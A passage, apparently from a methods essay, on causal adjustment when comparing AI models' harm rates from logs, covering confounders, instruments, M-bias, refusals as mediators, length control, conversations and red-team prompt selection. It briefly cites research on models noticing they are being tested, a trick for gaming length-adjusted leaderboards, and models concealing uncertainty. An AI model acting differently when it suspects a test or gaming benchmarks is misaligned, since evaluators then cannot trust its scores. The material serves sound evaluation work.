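Pearl's back-door criterion, from 1993, tests whether a set of features is enough to adjust for. As Truong and Koyejo state it, the set must contain nothing that the model influences, and it must block every path between the model and harm that starts with an arrow pointing into the model. If the set passes, averaging the within-group gaps over the target, as Δ(q) does, gives the causal difference.

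Adjusting for a feature blocks a path through it unless the feature is a collider on that path, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider already blocks the path, and adjusting for it or for anything it affects opens the path.

Suppose a company's router uses both the subscription tier and a risk score. Two paths enter the model from behind:

model ← tier ← user's purpose → kind of prompt → harm

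model ← risk score ← kind of prompt → harm

The kind of prompt lies on both paths and is not a collider on either, so adjusting for it alone is enough. If nobody sorted the prompts into kinds, adjusting for both tier and risk score also works. Both are needed because the tier blocks only the upper path and the score blocks only the lower one. An analyst who knows everything the router used can therefore compare the models without classifying any prompts, as long as both models answered some prompts at each combination of tier and score.

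The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, as *Covariate association eliminating weights* notes, so a set that fails it may occasionally still work. Using the criterion also requires knowing the whole diagram, including how the features affect each other, which is a bigger limitation because few analysts know that much about their logs.

### A rule for incomplete knowledge

VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, proposes a rule that needs only two answers about each feature: whether it affects the assignment, and whether it affects the outcome. Applied to harm rates, the rule is to

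- adjust for every feature, fixed before the model responded, that affects which model answered, how likely harm is, or both;
- leave out any feature known to affect the assignment and to have no other connection with harm;
- add any proxy for an unrecorded cause of both.

The core of the rule, the "disjunctive cause criterion", comes from a 2011 paper by VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser. They proved that if some set of the recorded features removes the confounding, then the set of all recorded features that affect assignment or harm also removes it. The proof doesn't apply if no set of recorded features is sufficient, and VanderWeele stresses that nobody can be certain of having removed all confounding from observational data.

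He compares this with two simpler rules. Adjusting for everything that came before the exposure (here, the model's response) can bring in colliders. Adjusting only for common causes of the exposure and the outcome can leave out features that would have corrected the comparison. When users pick from a menu, for example, the only common cause is their purpose, which nobody recorded. The kind of prompt doesn't affect their choice, so the common-cause rule omits it, and B looks 6.6 points worse than A. VanderWeele's rule includes the kind of prompt because it affects harm, and B then comes out 3 points better than A on the even mix.

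It is also worth including a feature that affects harm but not which model receives the prompt. Suppose long prompts lead to harm more often, but both models received the same share of them. Adjusting for length makes the estimate slightly more precise, as adjusting for the kind of prompt did under random assignment. It also protects against bias if the analyst is wrong and the shares differ.

Proxies need more care. For example, the number of a user's past prompts that a filter blocked might stand in for the user's purpose. VanderWeele says that adjusting for such a proxy usually reduces bias but can sometimes increase it, and he would adjust only for proxies of a known common cause. Some unrecorded difference between the prompts will probably remain even then, but removing part of the bias is usually better than removing none. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* warns that this remaining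 difference may lead software for finding adjustment sets to reject the features the rule selects, and that accepting the rejection could be unwise.

### Features that affect only the assignment

Companies can introduce a new model gradually by splitting accounts at random into traffic buckets and sending a larger share of prompts to the new model in some buckets than in others. The bucket then affects which model answers and has no other connection with harm. Statisticians call such a feature an instrumental variable, or instrument. Adjusting for an instrument can make the comparison worse, even though it looks like a confounder because it is related to both the model and the harm rate.

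Suppose that in the running example nobody recorded whether each prompt was blunt or disguised, and that the 2,000 prompts came from two buckets, each with 500 blunt and 500 disguised prompts. Each model's totals are the same as before.

| | Prompts to A | A's harm rate | Prompts to B | B's harm rate | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket 1 | 300 blunt | 2.0% | 200 blunt, 500 disguised | 11.0% | +9.0 |
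| Bucket 2 | 500 blunt, 200 disguised | 7.1% | 300 disguised | 15.0% | +7.9 |

Averaged over the buckets, B looks 8.4 points worse. It looked 6.6 points worse without adjustment and is actually 3 points better, so adjusting increased the bias from 9.6 points to 11.4. This happened because the random part of the assignment came from the bucket. Within a bucket that randomness is gone, and the remaining variation in assignment depends more heavily on the kind of prompt.

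Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, gives a formula for linear models. Put every variable on a scale where its variance is 1. Let c₁ be the effect of the hidden factor on the assignment, c₂ its effect on the outcome, and c₃ the effect of the instrument on the assignment. The bias without adjustment is B₀ = c₁c₂. With adjustment for the instrument, it becomes

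B_z = B₀ / (1 − c₃²)

The instrument accounts for a share c₃² of the variance in the assignment. Holding it fixed removes that share but leaves the hidden factor's contribution unchanged, so the hidden factor accounts for a larger share of the variance that remains. In the example, c₃ is 0.4, so the bias is multiplied by 1/0.84 = 1.19 and rises from 9.6 to 11.4. At c₃ = 0.9, it would grow more than fivefold. If there is no bias to begin with, adjusting for the instrument only makes the estimate less precise.

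Many features have a strong effect on the assignment but a weak effect on harm. Pearl shows that, when all the effects are positive, adjusting for such a feature reduces bias only if its effect on the outcome is at least c₃B₀ / (1 − c₃²), where c₃ is its effect on the assignment and B₀ is the bias from a hidden factor. With a hidden bias of 0.1, a feature with c₃ = 0.3 needs an effect of 0.03, but one with c₃ = 0.8 needs 0.22. He therefore advises ranking features by their importance for the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes such as harm, the formula is only a guide, because in non-linear models adjusting for an instrument (a feature that affects the outcome only through the assignment) can also reduce bias, or create some where none existed.

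VanderWeele expects analysts to find few features they can safely exclude on these grounds, because doing so requires knowing that the feature has no other connection with the outcome. Random traffic buckets are an unusually clear case, since the company wrote the code that assigns them. Tiers and release dates don't qualify, because the prompts differ across tiers and dates.

A bucket is still useful outside the adjustment. Pearl points out that if adjusting for a valid instrument changes the estimate, there is probably hidden confounding, and here the gap moved from 6.6 to 8.4. The analyst can also estimate the gap by comparing whole buckets. There were 83 harmful responses per thousand prompts in bucket 1 and 95 in bucket 2, while B answered 70% of the prompts in bucket 1 and 30% in bucket 2. Raising B's share by 40 points therefore lowered the harm rate by 1.2 points, and dividing −1.2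 by 0.4 gives the correct gap of −3 points. In general, this method measures the gap only for prompts whose model depended on the bucket. The result matches the even mix here because the bucket changed the model for 200 prompts of each kind.

### Colliders that come before the response

A feature can be a collider even if it precedes the response. Suppose model B answers 80% of business customers' prompts, model A answers 80% of free users' prompts, and each group sends 500 blunt and 500 disguised prompts. Each model then receives 500 of each kind, and the unadjusted comparison correctly puts B's harm rate 3 points below A's. Before either model responds, the company's software flags all disguised prompts and all prompts from free users, which makes the flag a collider.

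| | A's harm rate | B's harm rate | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged (500 prompts) | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 |
| Flagged (1,500 prompts) | 12.0% | 12.7% | +0.7 |

The average over all the prompts is now 0.25 points against B. Adjusting for the flag created a bias of more than 3 points in a comparison that had none. Business customers' prompts are flagged only if they are disguised, while free users' blunt prompts are flagged too, so 83% of B's flagged prompts are disguised, compared with 56% of A's. This is M-bias, named after the shape of its diagram: model ← tier → flag ← kind of prompt → harm.

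M-bias is usually much smaller than this. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) finds that in linear models it tends to be small compared with ordinary confounding, and concludes that adjusting for a doubtful feature is generally the better choice. M-bias passes through four links, and its size is roughly the product of their strengths. If each link has a strength of 0.3, the bias is about 0.008, whereas a confounder with two links of that strength causes a bias of 0.09. Adjusting for the flag causes so much bias because the flag follows its rule without exception and the tier largely determines the model.

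VanderWeele's rule would exclude the flag, since it affects neither the assignment nor harm. If the router also read the flag, the rule would include it. A company studying its own logs can usually look up how the software sets the flag and adjust for those inputs instead. Adjusting for tier as well as the flag brings the gap back to −3.

### Ten candidate features

The table applies the rule to features that logs and benchmarks often contain.

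| Feature | Adjust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Yes | Users and benchmarks differ in topic, and so do harm rates |
| Directness of the request | Yes | Disguised requests draw more harm; labellers should judge directness without seeing the response |
| Language | Yes | A regional launch ties language to the model, and safety training may work less well in some languages |
| Length | Usually | It may affect harm, and some routers use it |
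| Date | If both models were in use at the time | It stands for changes in users and their methods |
| Platform | If both models ran on it | Different platforms attract different users and may have different default models |
| User history | If it predates the use of either model | It is a proxy for purpose and skill; later history may reflect how the model treated the user |
| System prompt | Not when comparing products | It is part of the product; a comparison of the weights alone should hold it fixed or adjust for it |
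| Moderation score of the prompt alone | Yes | It predicts harm and may drive the routing |
| Number of earlier turns | Usually not | The model's own replies affect how long a conversation lasts |

These answers can change with how models are assigned. For example, if a company chose the model for each platform at random and the same kinds of people used every platform, platform would be an instrument. The turn count stops being a problem if the analyst compares only responses to first messages. In longer conversations, almost any feature of a later prompt may reflect the model's earlier replies, which the next section covers.

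### Severity labels for prompts

Severity is another useful feature, as long as it is graded on the prompt alone. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a Microsoft paper by Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), annotators wrote 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at four severity levels, from safe to high. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the other 961. Annotators then graded each prompt and each response independently on the same scale. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3.2%.

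Hu and colleagues note that the two models' prompts were not matched, so the models' harm rates can't be compared without adjustment. Comparing the models within each severity level would help, but the published totals suggest that adjusting for severity alone wouldn't be enough. Of the 141 responses with any harmful content, 32 came from prompts that the annotators had graded safe. The other 109 came from prompts graded harmful, 12.8% of which drew a harmful response. That implies about 850 harmful prompts and 400 safe ones, so the harm rate for safe prompts was about 8%, not far below the 12.8% for harmful ones.

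The label separates prompts better when the harm is more serious. Under 1% of responses to safe prompts contained harm of medium or high severity, compared with about 5% of responses to the other prompts. Category also matters. When a prompt contained sexual content, 24.9% of responses did too, while the rate in the other categories was 7% to 11%. An analyst should therefore adjust for category and severity together.

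Some datasets' severity grades are useless for adjustment because they depend partly on the response. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), for example, annotators graded each question and answer as a pair. Adjusting for these grades would mean comparing A and B only where their responses were about equally harmful, which would remove the difference under study.

A label must also mean the same thing in both prompt sets. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) takes its prompt labels from the source datasets. In one source the label marks a harmful instruction, but in two others it marks a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the model's instructions. If model A's prompts came from the first source and model B's from the other two, adjusting for the label would treat two different kinds of prompt as alike.

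### Automatic selection

When there are many candidate features, letting a regression keep only those that best predict harm can drop an important confounder. Suppose 90% of B's prompts and 10% of A's are in French, and French raises both models' harm rates by 2 points. Leaving out language then shifts the gap by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, making B look worse relative to A. With 1,000 prompts per model and an average harm rate of 9%, the standard error of the language effect is about 2.1 points, so language would pass a significance test only about one time in six. The rest of the time, the analyst would report a gap with a bias of 1.6 points, which is larger than its standard error of about 1.3 points.

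Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, solve this with double selection:

1. Select the features that predict the treatment, here which model answered.
2. Select the features that predict the outcome, here harm.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every feature selected in either step.

Language is almost certain to pass the first step, because the share of prompts in each language differs so much between the models. Including it raises the standard error of the gap to about 2.1 points, which fairly reflects how little the data can separate the effect of the model from that of the language. To select features, Belloni and colleagues mainly use the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. In their simulations, estimates after selecting on the outcome alone clustered around two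 separate values, while those after double selection closely followed a normal curve. When they reanalysed a well-known study of abortion and crime with controls chosen by their method, the estimated effect became imprecise.

Double selection assumes that a fairly small number of the candidate features is enough to remove the confounding. It doesn't distinguish confounders from mediators, and its first step would readily select an instrument such as a traffic bucket. Before running it, the analyst therefore has to remove instruments and anything the model influenced. Belloni and colleagues let the analyst add features that the lasso missed, provided these don't greatly outnumber the selected ones.

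Another common shortcut is to adjust for any feature that changes the estimate by more than 10%. VanderWeele objects that this rule can select a collider, and that chance alone can produce such a change. In the examples above, the rule would select both the traffic bucket and the flag.

Language models are not yet a proven substitute for this knowledge. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked three models to identify confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial that experts have studied repeatedly. In one of the better set-ups, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately whether each variable was related to taking the medication and to mortality, much like the two questions in VanderWeele's rule. It marked 80–86% of the variables that experts had chosen as confounders, but also 65–74% of those they had rejected. When they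 asked directly about confounding, reordering the answer options changed the classification of 37% of variables with Claude and 66% with GPT-4o.

Those models are two years old, and newer ones may do better. The test was also easier than this task, since discussions of the trial were probably in the training data, while few people have written about what confounds a comparison of chatbot logs. A language model can reasonably suggest candidate features, but someone who knows how the router works should decide which to keep.

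### Fixing the list in advance

The choice of features can decide which model looks safer. In the running example, B is 6.6 points worse with no adjustment, 8.4 points worse after adjusting for the bucket, and 3 points better after adjusting for the kind of prompt. A developer who sees all three numbers before choosing can easily justify the favourable one, and may sincerely believe the justification.

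Analysts should write down the target distribution, the assignment process and the list of features before they look at the harm rates, with a reason for each feature they include or reject. People who label prompts should see neither the response nor the model's name. Analysts can also do much of the checking beforehand, because comparing the two prompt sets and running the first step of double selection require only the features and the model's name. If they later find a good reason to change the list, they can report the results for both versions and explain the change.

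## Features the model itself has influenced

Logs also record what happened after the model began to respond, such as whether it refused, how long its response was and what the user wrote next. An analyst may want to adjust for these features because they often predict harm better than anything about the prompt. However, adjusting for one of them removes the part of the difference in harm between two models that arises through that feature, so the result is no longer the total difference.

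### Refusals

Suppose models A and B receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts. A refuses 20% of them and B refuses 80%, and refusals are always harmless. Of the prompts they answer, A gives harmful responses to 50% and B to 60%. A gives 400 harmful responses in total and B gives 120, for harm rates of 40% and 12%. B's harm rate is 28 points lower overall but 10 points higher among answered prompts.

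Part of this reversal comes from the blocked route. B prevents most of its harm by refusing, and a comparison of answered prompts leaves that out. This would be true even if each model refused prompts at random. The 50% and 60% would then be the harm rates if both models had to answer every prompt. Those rates are legitimate to estimate, but they aren't what most people want to know when they choose a model.

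Models don't refuse at random, however, so the two groups of answered prompts also differ. Suppose 200 of the prompts are disguised and 800 are blunt, and B recognises and refuses every blunt one:

| | Disguised: answered | Harmful | Blunt: answered | Harmful | Harm rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 160 (80%) | 600 | 240 (40%) | 50% |
| Model B | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0 | none | 60% |

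Both models answered all the disguised prompts, and B's harm rate on them is 20 points lower. B looks worse across all answered prompts because it answered only disguised ones, which made up a quarter of the prompts A answered. Whether a prompt was answered is a collider, since it depends on both the model and the kind of prompt. Although the models received identical prompts, restricting the analysis to answered prompts compares them on different mixes of prompts.

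Adjusting for the kind of prompt would correct for this selection on the disguised prompts, but the log doesn't contain what B would have written in reply to the blunt ones. If both models had to answer everything, B's harm rate could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, depending on its 800 missing answers, and A's could be from 40% to 60%.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) found the same pattern in real data, with social bias as the outcome instead of harm. The test consists of questions about social groups that can't be answered from the information given, so the right response is "unknown". After a round of safety training, the model abstained on 92.8% of these questions, up from 80.1%, and stereotyped answers fell from 17.2% to 6.7% of all questions. Yet among the questions it did answer, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 86.2%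 to 93.0%.

Han followed individual questions to see why. Before the safety training, the model gave 1,397 stereotyped answers and 223 that went against the stereotype. After it, the model abstained on 827 of the first group (59%) and 168 of the second (75%), and it gave stereotyped answers to only 11 questions it had previously abstained on. The stereotyped share of the remaining answers rose because the training removed proportionally more of the answers that went against the stereotype. Reporting only that share would have made a large improvement look like a setback.

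A harm rate is the answer rate multiplied by the harm rate among answers, and Han uses this to split a difference into two parts that add up exactly. Going from A to B in the refusal example,

change in harm rate = 50% × (−60 points) + 20% × (+10 points) = −30 + 2 = −28 points.

The first part multiplies A's harm rate among answers by the change in the answer rate, and the second multiplies B's answer rate by the change in the harm rate among answers. Starting from B instead gives −36 and +8, so the split depends on which model comes first. Han also warns that the second part doesn't measure what the model would tend to say, because it compares answers to different questions.

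Some evaluations discard refusals before scoring, which readers may not notice. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what this removes from tests of bias. The study's filter caught 154 genuine refusals among 720 responses from three small models, all from Llama 3.1 8B. On one of the two sets of prompts, that model refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. None of seven scoring tools reliably detected this difference, even when the refusals were included.

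The measured refusal rate also depends on how a refusal is defined. On the other set of prompts, Llama's refusal rate was 1.76 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans. The ratio would have been 1.15 if the filter had missed refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores of completed answers. For harm rates, evaluators should report the total rate first, because the other two numbers can't be interpreted without it. They should also report refusals of harmless prompts, since a model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero.

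### Total and direct effects

The difference Δ(q) that the earlier sections estimated is a *total effect*. It compares what happens when each model responds in its own way, including any refusals. Now let m be a value of some feature that the model influences, and let Y(B, m) be the mark that B's response would get if someone fixed the feature at m. The *controlled direct effect* is the difference that remains when the feature has the same value for both models:

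Total effect = average of Y(B) − Y(A)

Controlled direct effect at m = average of Y(B, m) − Y(A, m)

In the refusal example, fixing the feature at "answered" shows how the models would compare if neither could refuse. The direct effect is zero if the feature is fixed at "refused", because refusals are harmless.

A direct effect is worth estimating if the route blocked by adjustment won't exist in the intended use. For example, people who download a model's weights may be able to train away its refusals, so a developer deciding whether to release them needs to know what the model would write without refusing. A direct effect is also useful if the feature distorts the judge's scores without changing the harm. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers normally wants the total effect.

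Estimating a direct effect requires stronger assumptions. Giving both models the same prompts rules out confounding between the model and harm, but some prompt features may still affect both the mediator and harm. Disguise, for example, affects both refusal and harm. The analyst has to adjust for all of these features as well. Each value of the mediator must also occur with both models.

The features that most often cause trouble are these:

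| Feature | How the model influences it | What adjusting for it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It declines some prompts | Harm it avoided by declining |
| Response length | It writes more or less | Harm contained in the extra detail |
| Visible reasoning | It writes the reasoning before its answer | Harm it avoided or caused because of what it had noticed |
| Later user messages | Users react to its replies | Harm that its replies provoked or headed off |
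| Prompt label from a judge who saw the response | The response affects the judge's opinion of the prompt | Part of the difference in harm itself |

The last of these is a consequence of the response rather than a route to harm, like the severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Visible reasoning can mislead even in an experiment. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied sentences in which a model's reasoning treats the prompt as a test. It reports that cutting sentences about capability tests made almost no difference to how often the model refused. The model refused in 45.5% of 14,240 continuations with the sentence kept and 45.7% of 14,240 with it cut.

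Sorting the runs by whether the model's later reasoning mentioned a test changes the sentence's apparent effect, but cutting the sentence also changed which runs ended up in each group. Among runs that didn't mention a test, the model refused 44.9% of the time with the sentence and 32.9% without it, so the sentence seems to raise refusals by 12 points. Among runs that did mention one, the rates were 46.5% with the sentence and 54.0% without it, so it seems to lower refusals by 7.5 points.

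A model's reasoning also affects the judge, and many developers don't show it to outsiders. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their judge, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, the error roughly tripled. If only one model's reasoning is available, hiding it from the judge is the fairest option, although the judge will then miss some misbehaviour by both models.

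### Adjusting for length and style on purpose

Two well-known leaderboards deliberately adjust for features of the response. Both measure which response a judge or user prefers, not whether it is harmful.

AlpacaEval has a judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports how often the judge prefers the model's. The judge tends to prefer longer responses. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9%, and when they told it to be detailed, the rate was 64.3%. They describe length as an undesirable mediator and try to estimate the direct effect of the model with length held equal. They fit a regression for the chance that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

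P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The θ terms are each model's general strength, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is how much length matters. The tanh function makes very large differences in length count for little more than fairly large ones. The last term lets a model do better on some instructions than others, and γ_x is the instruction's difficulty. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning across the 805 instructions.

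Adjusting for length narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the correlation with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that this was more than chance was modest (p = 0.07). Adjustment also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's responses to a few characters and leave only the good ones at full length, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When GPT-4's responses were cut this way, its win rate was 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after. A penalty that kept φ small lowered the adjusted rate, but only to 12.2%.

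Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people want to compare models as if their responses were equally long. It also requires each model to have written responses about as long as the baseline's, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The adjustment is also incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length a model was told to aim for moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

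A more serious objection is that a shorter response may really be worse. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared unadjusted and length-controlled win rates with people's choices. When GPT-4 answered concisely, people preferred its responses 10.8% of the time. The unadjusted win rate was 16.0% and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The length-controlled rate was also further from people's choices for the other two styles tested. Length control can therefore improve the ranking of many models while moving an individual model's score away from human judgement. This is probably because it removes some of the value of a fuller answer along with the judge's bias.

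In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists to the regression that turns votes into ratings. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length is a mediator because the model produces it, although Li and colleagues call it a confounder. They do warn that length and quality may be correlated, for example when a response explains its reasoning.

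Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested such adjustments on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. The adjusted ranking agreed no better with tests of capability, though it should have if the adjustment had removed mainly bias. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven capability benchmarks, though none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that votes alone can't show how much of the effect of style is bias and how much is quality, and recommend publishing both rankings.

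Comparing model judges with people can help to separate judge error from real differences in harm. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the response with more formatting 57% of the time, while four of five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The judges' excess preference for formatting is an error. If a judge similarly marks long responses as harmful too often, the evaluator should correct the judge's errors against human labels. Adjusting the harm rate for length could also remove real differences in harm, since a long response that helps with fraud may be more harmful because it explains more steps.

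If the effect of length is of interest, the best approach is to assign the length of the responses. Han trained a model to write in a shorter, plainer style and found that it included required investment warnings about 22 points less often than the original. Adjusting for length in a regression reversed the sign of the difference, but Han rejected that result because length was a consequence of the training. Instead, Han told both models to write responses of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap was 3 to 5 points at the two longer lengths and indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. This suggests that brevity could account for most of the drop in warnings, but Han couldn't confirm from the saved records which version of the model had produced which responses.

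### Conversations

In a conversation, the user's second message is a reaction to the model's first response and also affects its next one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured one such reaction by comparing occasions when a chatbot refused a prompt with occasions when it answered a nearly identical one. He had precise enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

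Refusals may also change what users write. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations selected for risky prompts, users repeated or escalated their request in 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal. They tried to get round the model's restrictions in 17.3% of messages after a refusal and 4.6% of messages after an answer, although part of that difference may reflect the kind of user who gets refused. Later messages are therefore not a neutral set of prompts for comparing models.

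The simplest solution is to compare only responses to first messages, but this ignores any harm that emerges later.

Another solution is to give both models the same opening of a conversation and compare their next responses, as OpenAI did in Deployment Simulation. This estimates a direct effect, with the history held fixed, so it leaves out any harm that results from how a model's earlier replies change what users send next. In the first section's example, B's first replies lead 80% of users to send a disguised second message, compared with 20% for A. B causes less harm than A on openings from either model's conversations, yet its own users see more harm than A's. The omission matters less when conversations are short, and about 67% of those in Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample had no more than two user messages.

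If one model handles each conversation from start to finish and the company assigns it at random, the analyst can compare harm rates over whole conversations. The comparison is harder when a router can switch models partway through. Suppose the router assigns the first reply at random, 1,000 conversations to each model, but then sends 80% of disguised second messages to B and 80% of blunt ones to A. The second message is then both a consequence of the first reply and a confounder for the second response.

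The *g-formula*, a method from epidemiology, handles both roles. It weights the harm rates for each kind of second message by how often that kind follows the given model's own first reply:

harm rate with B throughout = Σ P(second message is x | B replied first) × P(harm | B replied first, second message is x, B replies again), summed over the kinds x.

With the running example's harm rates, and assuming that the first reply affects harm in the second response only through the kind of message it provokes, this is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.2% for B. For A it is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. Other analyses of the same log give very different answers:

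| Analysis of the second response | A's harm rate | B's harm rate | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only conversations where the router never switched | 3.1% | 14.2% | +11.1 |
| Adjusted for the second message, using an even mix | 11.0% | 8.0% | −3.0 |
| g-formula | 5.6% | 12.2% | +6.6 |

The first row exaggerates B's disadvantage because the router left B mostly with disguised messages and A mostly with blunt ones. The second row corrects for the router but also removes the effect of the models' first replies. Only the g-formula gives the difference in harm rate between using A throughout and using B throughout.

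For longer conversations, the analyst repeats the step at every turn, conditioning on everything recorded so far. This soon needs more data than most logs contain. Even with two kinds of message, ten user messages can form 1,024 sequences, and both models must have responded after each sequence that could occur. The method also requires that nothing unrecorded influences both the router and harm at any turn. Kireyev limits his analysis to whether users write again after the first response because later histories diverge too much for his method.

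The number of turns is also a poor feature to group by, because users decide whether to continue a conversation, and the answers they have received may affect that decision. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore don't conclude that longer conversations make people care less about formatting, even though they found that a typical difference in the use of bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning a vote in single-message conversations and 7% higher odds in longer ones.

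### Automated auditors

Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, uses one model, the auditor, to play the user and test another model. The auditor writes each message after reading the last reply, so two tested models that start from the same scenario soon face different prompts. The models' own behaviour causes these differences, so adjusting for the later messages would remove part of the effect that the audit measures. The evaluator should instead treat each audit as a single test and compare, for example, the share of audits in which each model gives a harmful response within ten messages.

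The comparison then requires the same scenarios, auditor and message limit for both models. Counting harm per response can mislead if the auditor stops at the first harmful response. Suppose it gets one on its second message to model A and on its eighth to model B. Half of A's responses are harmful and an eighth of B's are, but both models failed the audit. The per-response rates reflect that B took more messages to produce a harmful response, but they also depend on the stopping rule.

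An audit result also applies only to the auditor that produced it, which may be better at finding one model's weaknesses than another's. Sheahan and Carroll offer some reassurance, since Petri's ranking of models nearly matched their own from fixed WildChat openings. They suggest that both methods may measure general safety. Their more cautious explanation is that common failures, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals, dominate Petri's overall score. If so, the agreement would be weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri was designed to find.

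### Prompts kept because a model failed on them

Red teams often save the prompts that worked and discard the rest. If they tested only model A, the saved set is biased against A, even if they later run both models on it.

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt in the first half of a large pool and never responds harmfully to prompts in the second half, while model B does the reverse. Both have a true harm rate of 25% over the whole pool. A red team tries 1,000 prompts on A, 500 from each half, and keeps the 250 or so that draw a harmful response, all from the first half. When an evaluator runs both models again on the saved prompts, A's harm rate is 50% and B's is 0%. Comparing B's new responses with A's original ones would exaggerate the difference even more, because A's original responses to the saved prompts were all harmful.

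In general, let p_A and p_B be a prompt's chances of drawing a harmful response from A and B on one try. If the team keeps the prompts on which A failed once, the expected rates on a second run are

A: mean(p_A) + Var(p_A) / mean(p_A)

B: mean(p_B) + Cov(p_A, p_B) / mean(p_A)

In the example, the variance is 0.0625 and the covariance is −0.0625, so A's rate rises from 25% to 50% and B's falls from 25% to zero. If the two models had the same weaknesses, the variance and covariance would be equal and both rates would rise by the same amount. The bias against A is therefore probably smaller when the models are closely related. An important exception is a new version that the developer trained on the old version's recorded failures, since it may do well on those prompts without having improved much on others.

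Adjusting for recorded features can correct the problem if those features explain why A failed. In the running example, 91% of the prompts A failed on in the even mix would be disguised, and on a second run of those prompts A's harm rate would be 18.4% and B's 13.7%. Reweighting by the kind of prompt restores the 3-point gap, because the example assumes that all prompts of a kind are equally risky. In the example with two halves of the pool, reweighting can't help even if the log records which half each prompt came from, because no prompts from the second half remain.

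A team could instead keep the prompts on which a third model failed, which treats A and B alike if they share that model's weaknesses to the same extent. It is better to save every prompt the testers tried, including those that A handled safely. If that is too much to store, a random sample of the safely handled prompts is enough, as long as the team records the sampling rate so that an analyst can weight the sample to represent all of them.

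## Adjusting for the features that were recorded

After choosing the features, an evaluator can compute the adjusted harm rates in several ways. Some methods use how often each model responds harmfully to each kind of prompt, and others use how likely each kind of prompt was to go to each model. The methods agree exactly when there is a single feature with two values, but with many features the evaluator has to estimate these quantities by regression, and the methods then go wrong in different ways.

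### Standardisation and weighting

Standardisation averages each model's harm rates on the different kinds of prompt, weighting each kind by its share of the target. It is the calculation behind Δ(q) in the first section. On the even mix, it gave 11% for A and 8% for B.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figures without computing a harm rate for each kind of prompt. It uses the *propensity score* e(x), which here is the probability that a prompt of kind x went to B. B answered 200 of the 1,000 blunt prompts and 800 of the 1,000 disguised ones, so e(x) is 0.2 for blunt prompts and 0.8 for disguised ones. The method weights each of B's responses by 1/e(x) and each of A's by 1/(1 − e(x)).

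| | Harmful, blunt × weight | Harmful, disguised × weight | Weighted total | Share of 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 × 1.25 = 20 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 220 | 11% |
| Model B | 2 × 5 = 10 | 120 × 1.25 = 150 | 160 | 8% |

Each of A's disguised prompts gets a weight of 5 because 200 of them represent all 1,000 in the pool. Half of the 2,000 pooled prompts are disguised. If the target has a different mix, the evaluator also multiplies each prompt's weight by its kind's share of the target and divides by that kind's share of the pool.

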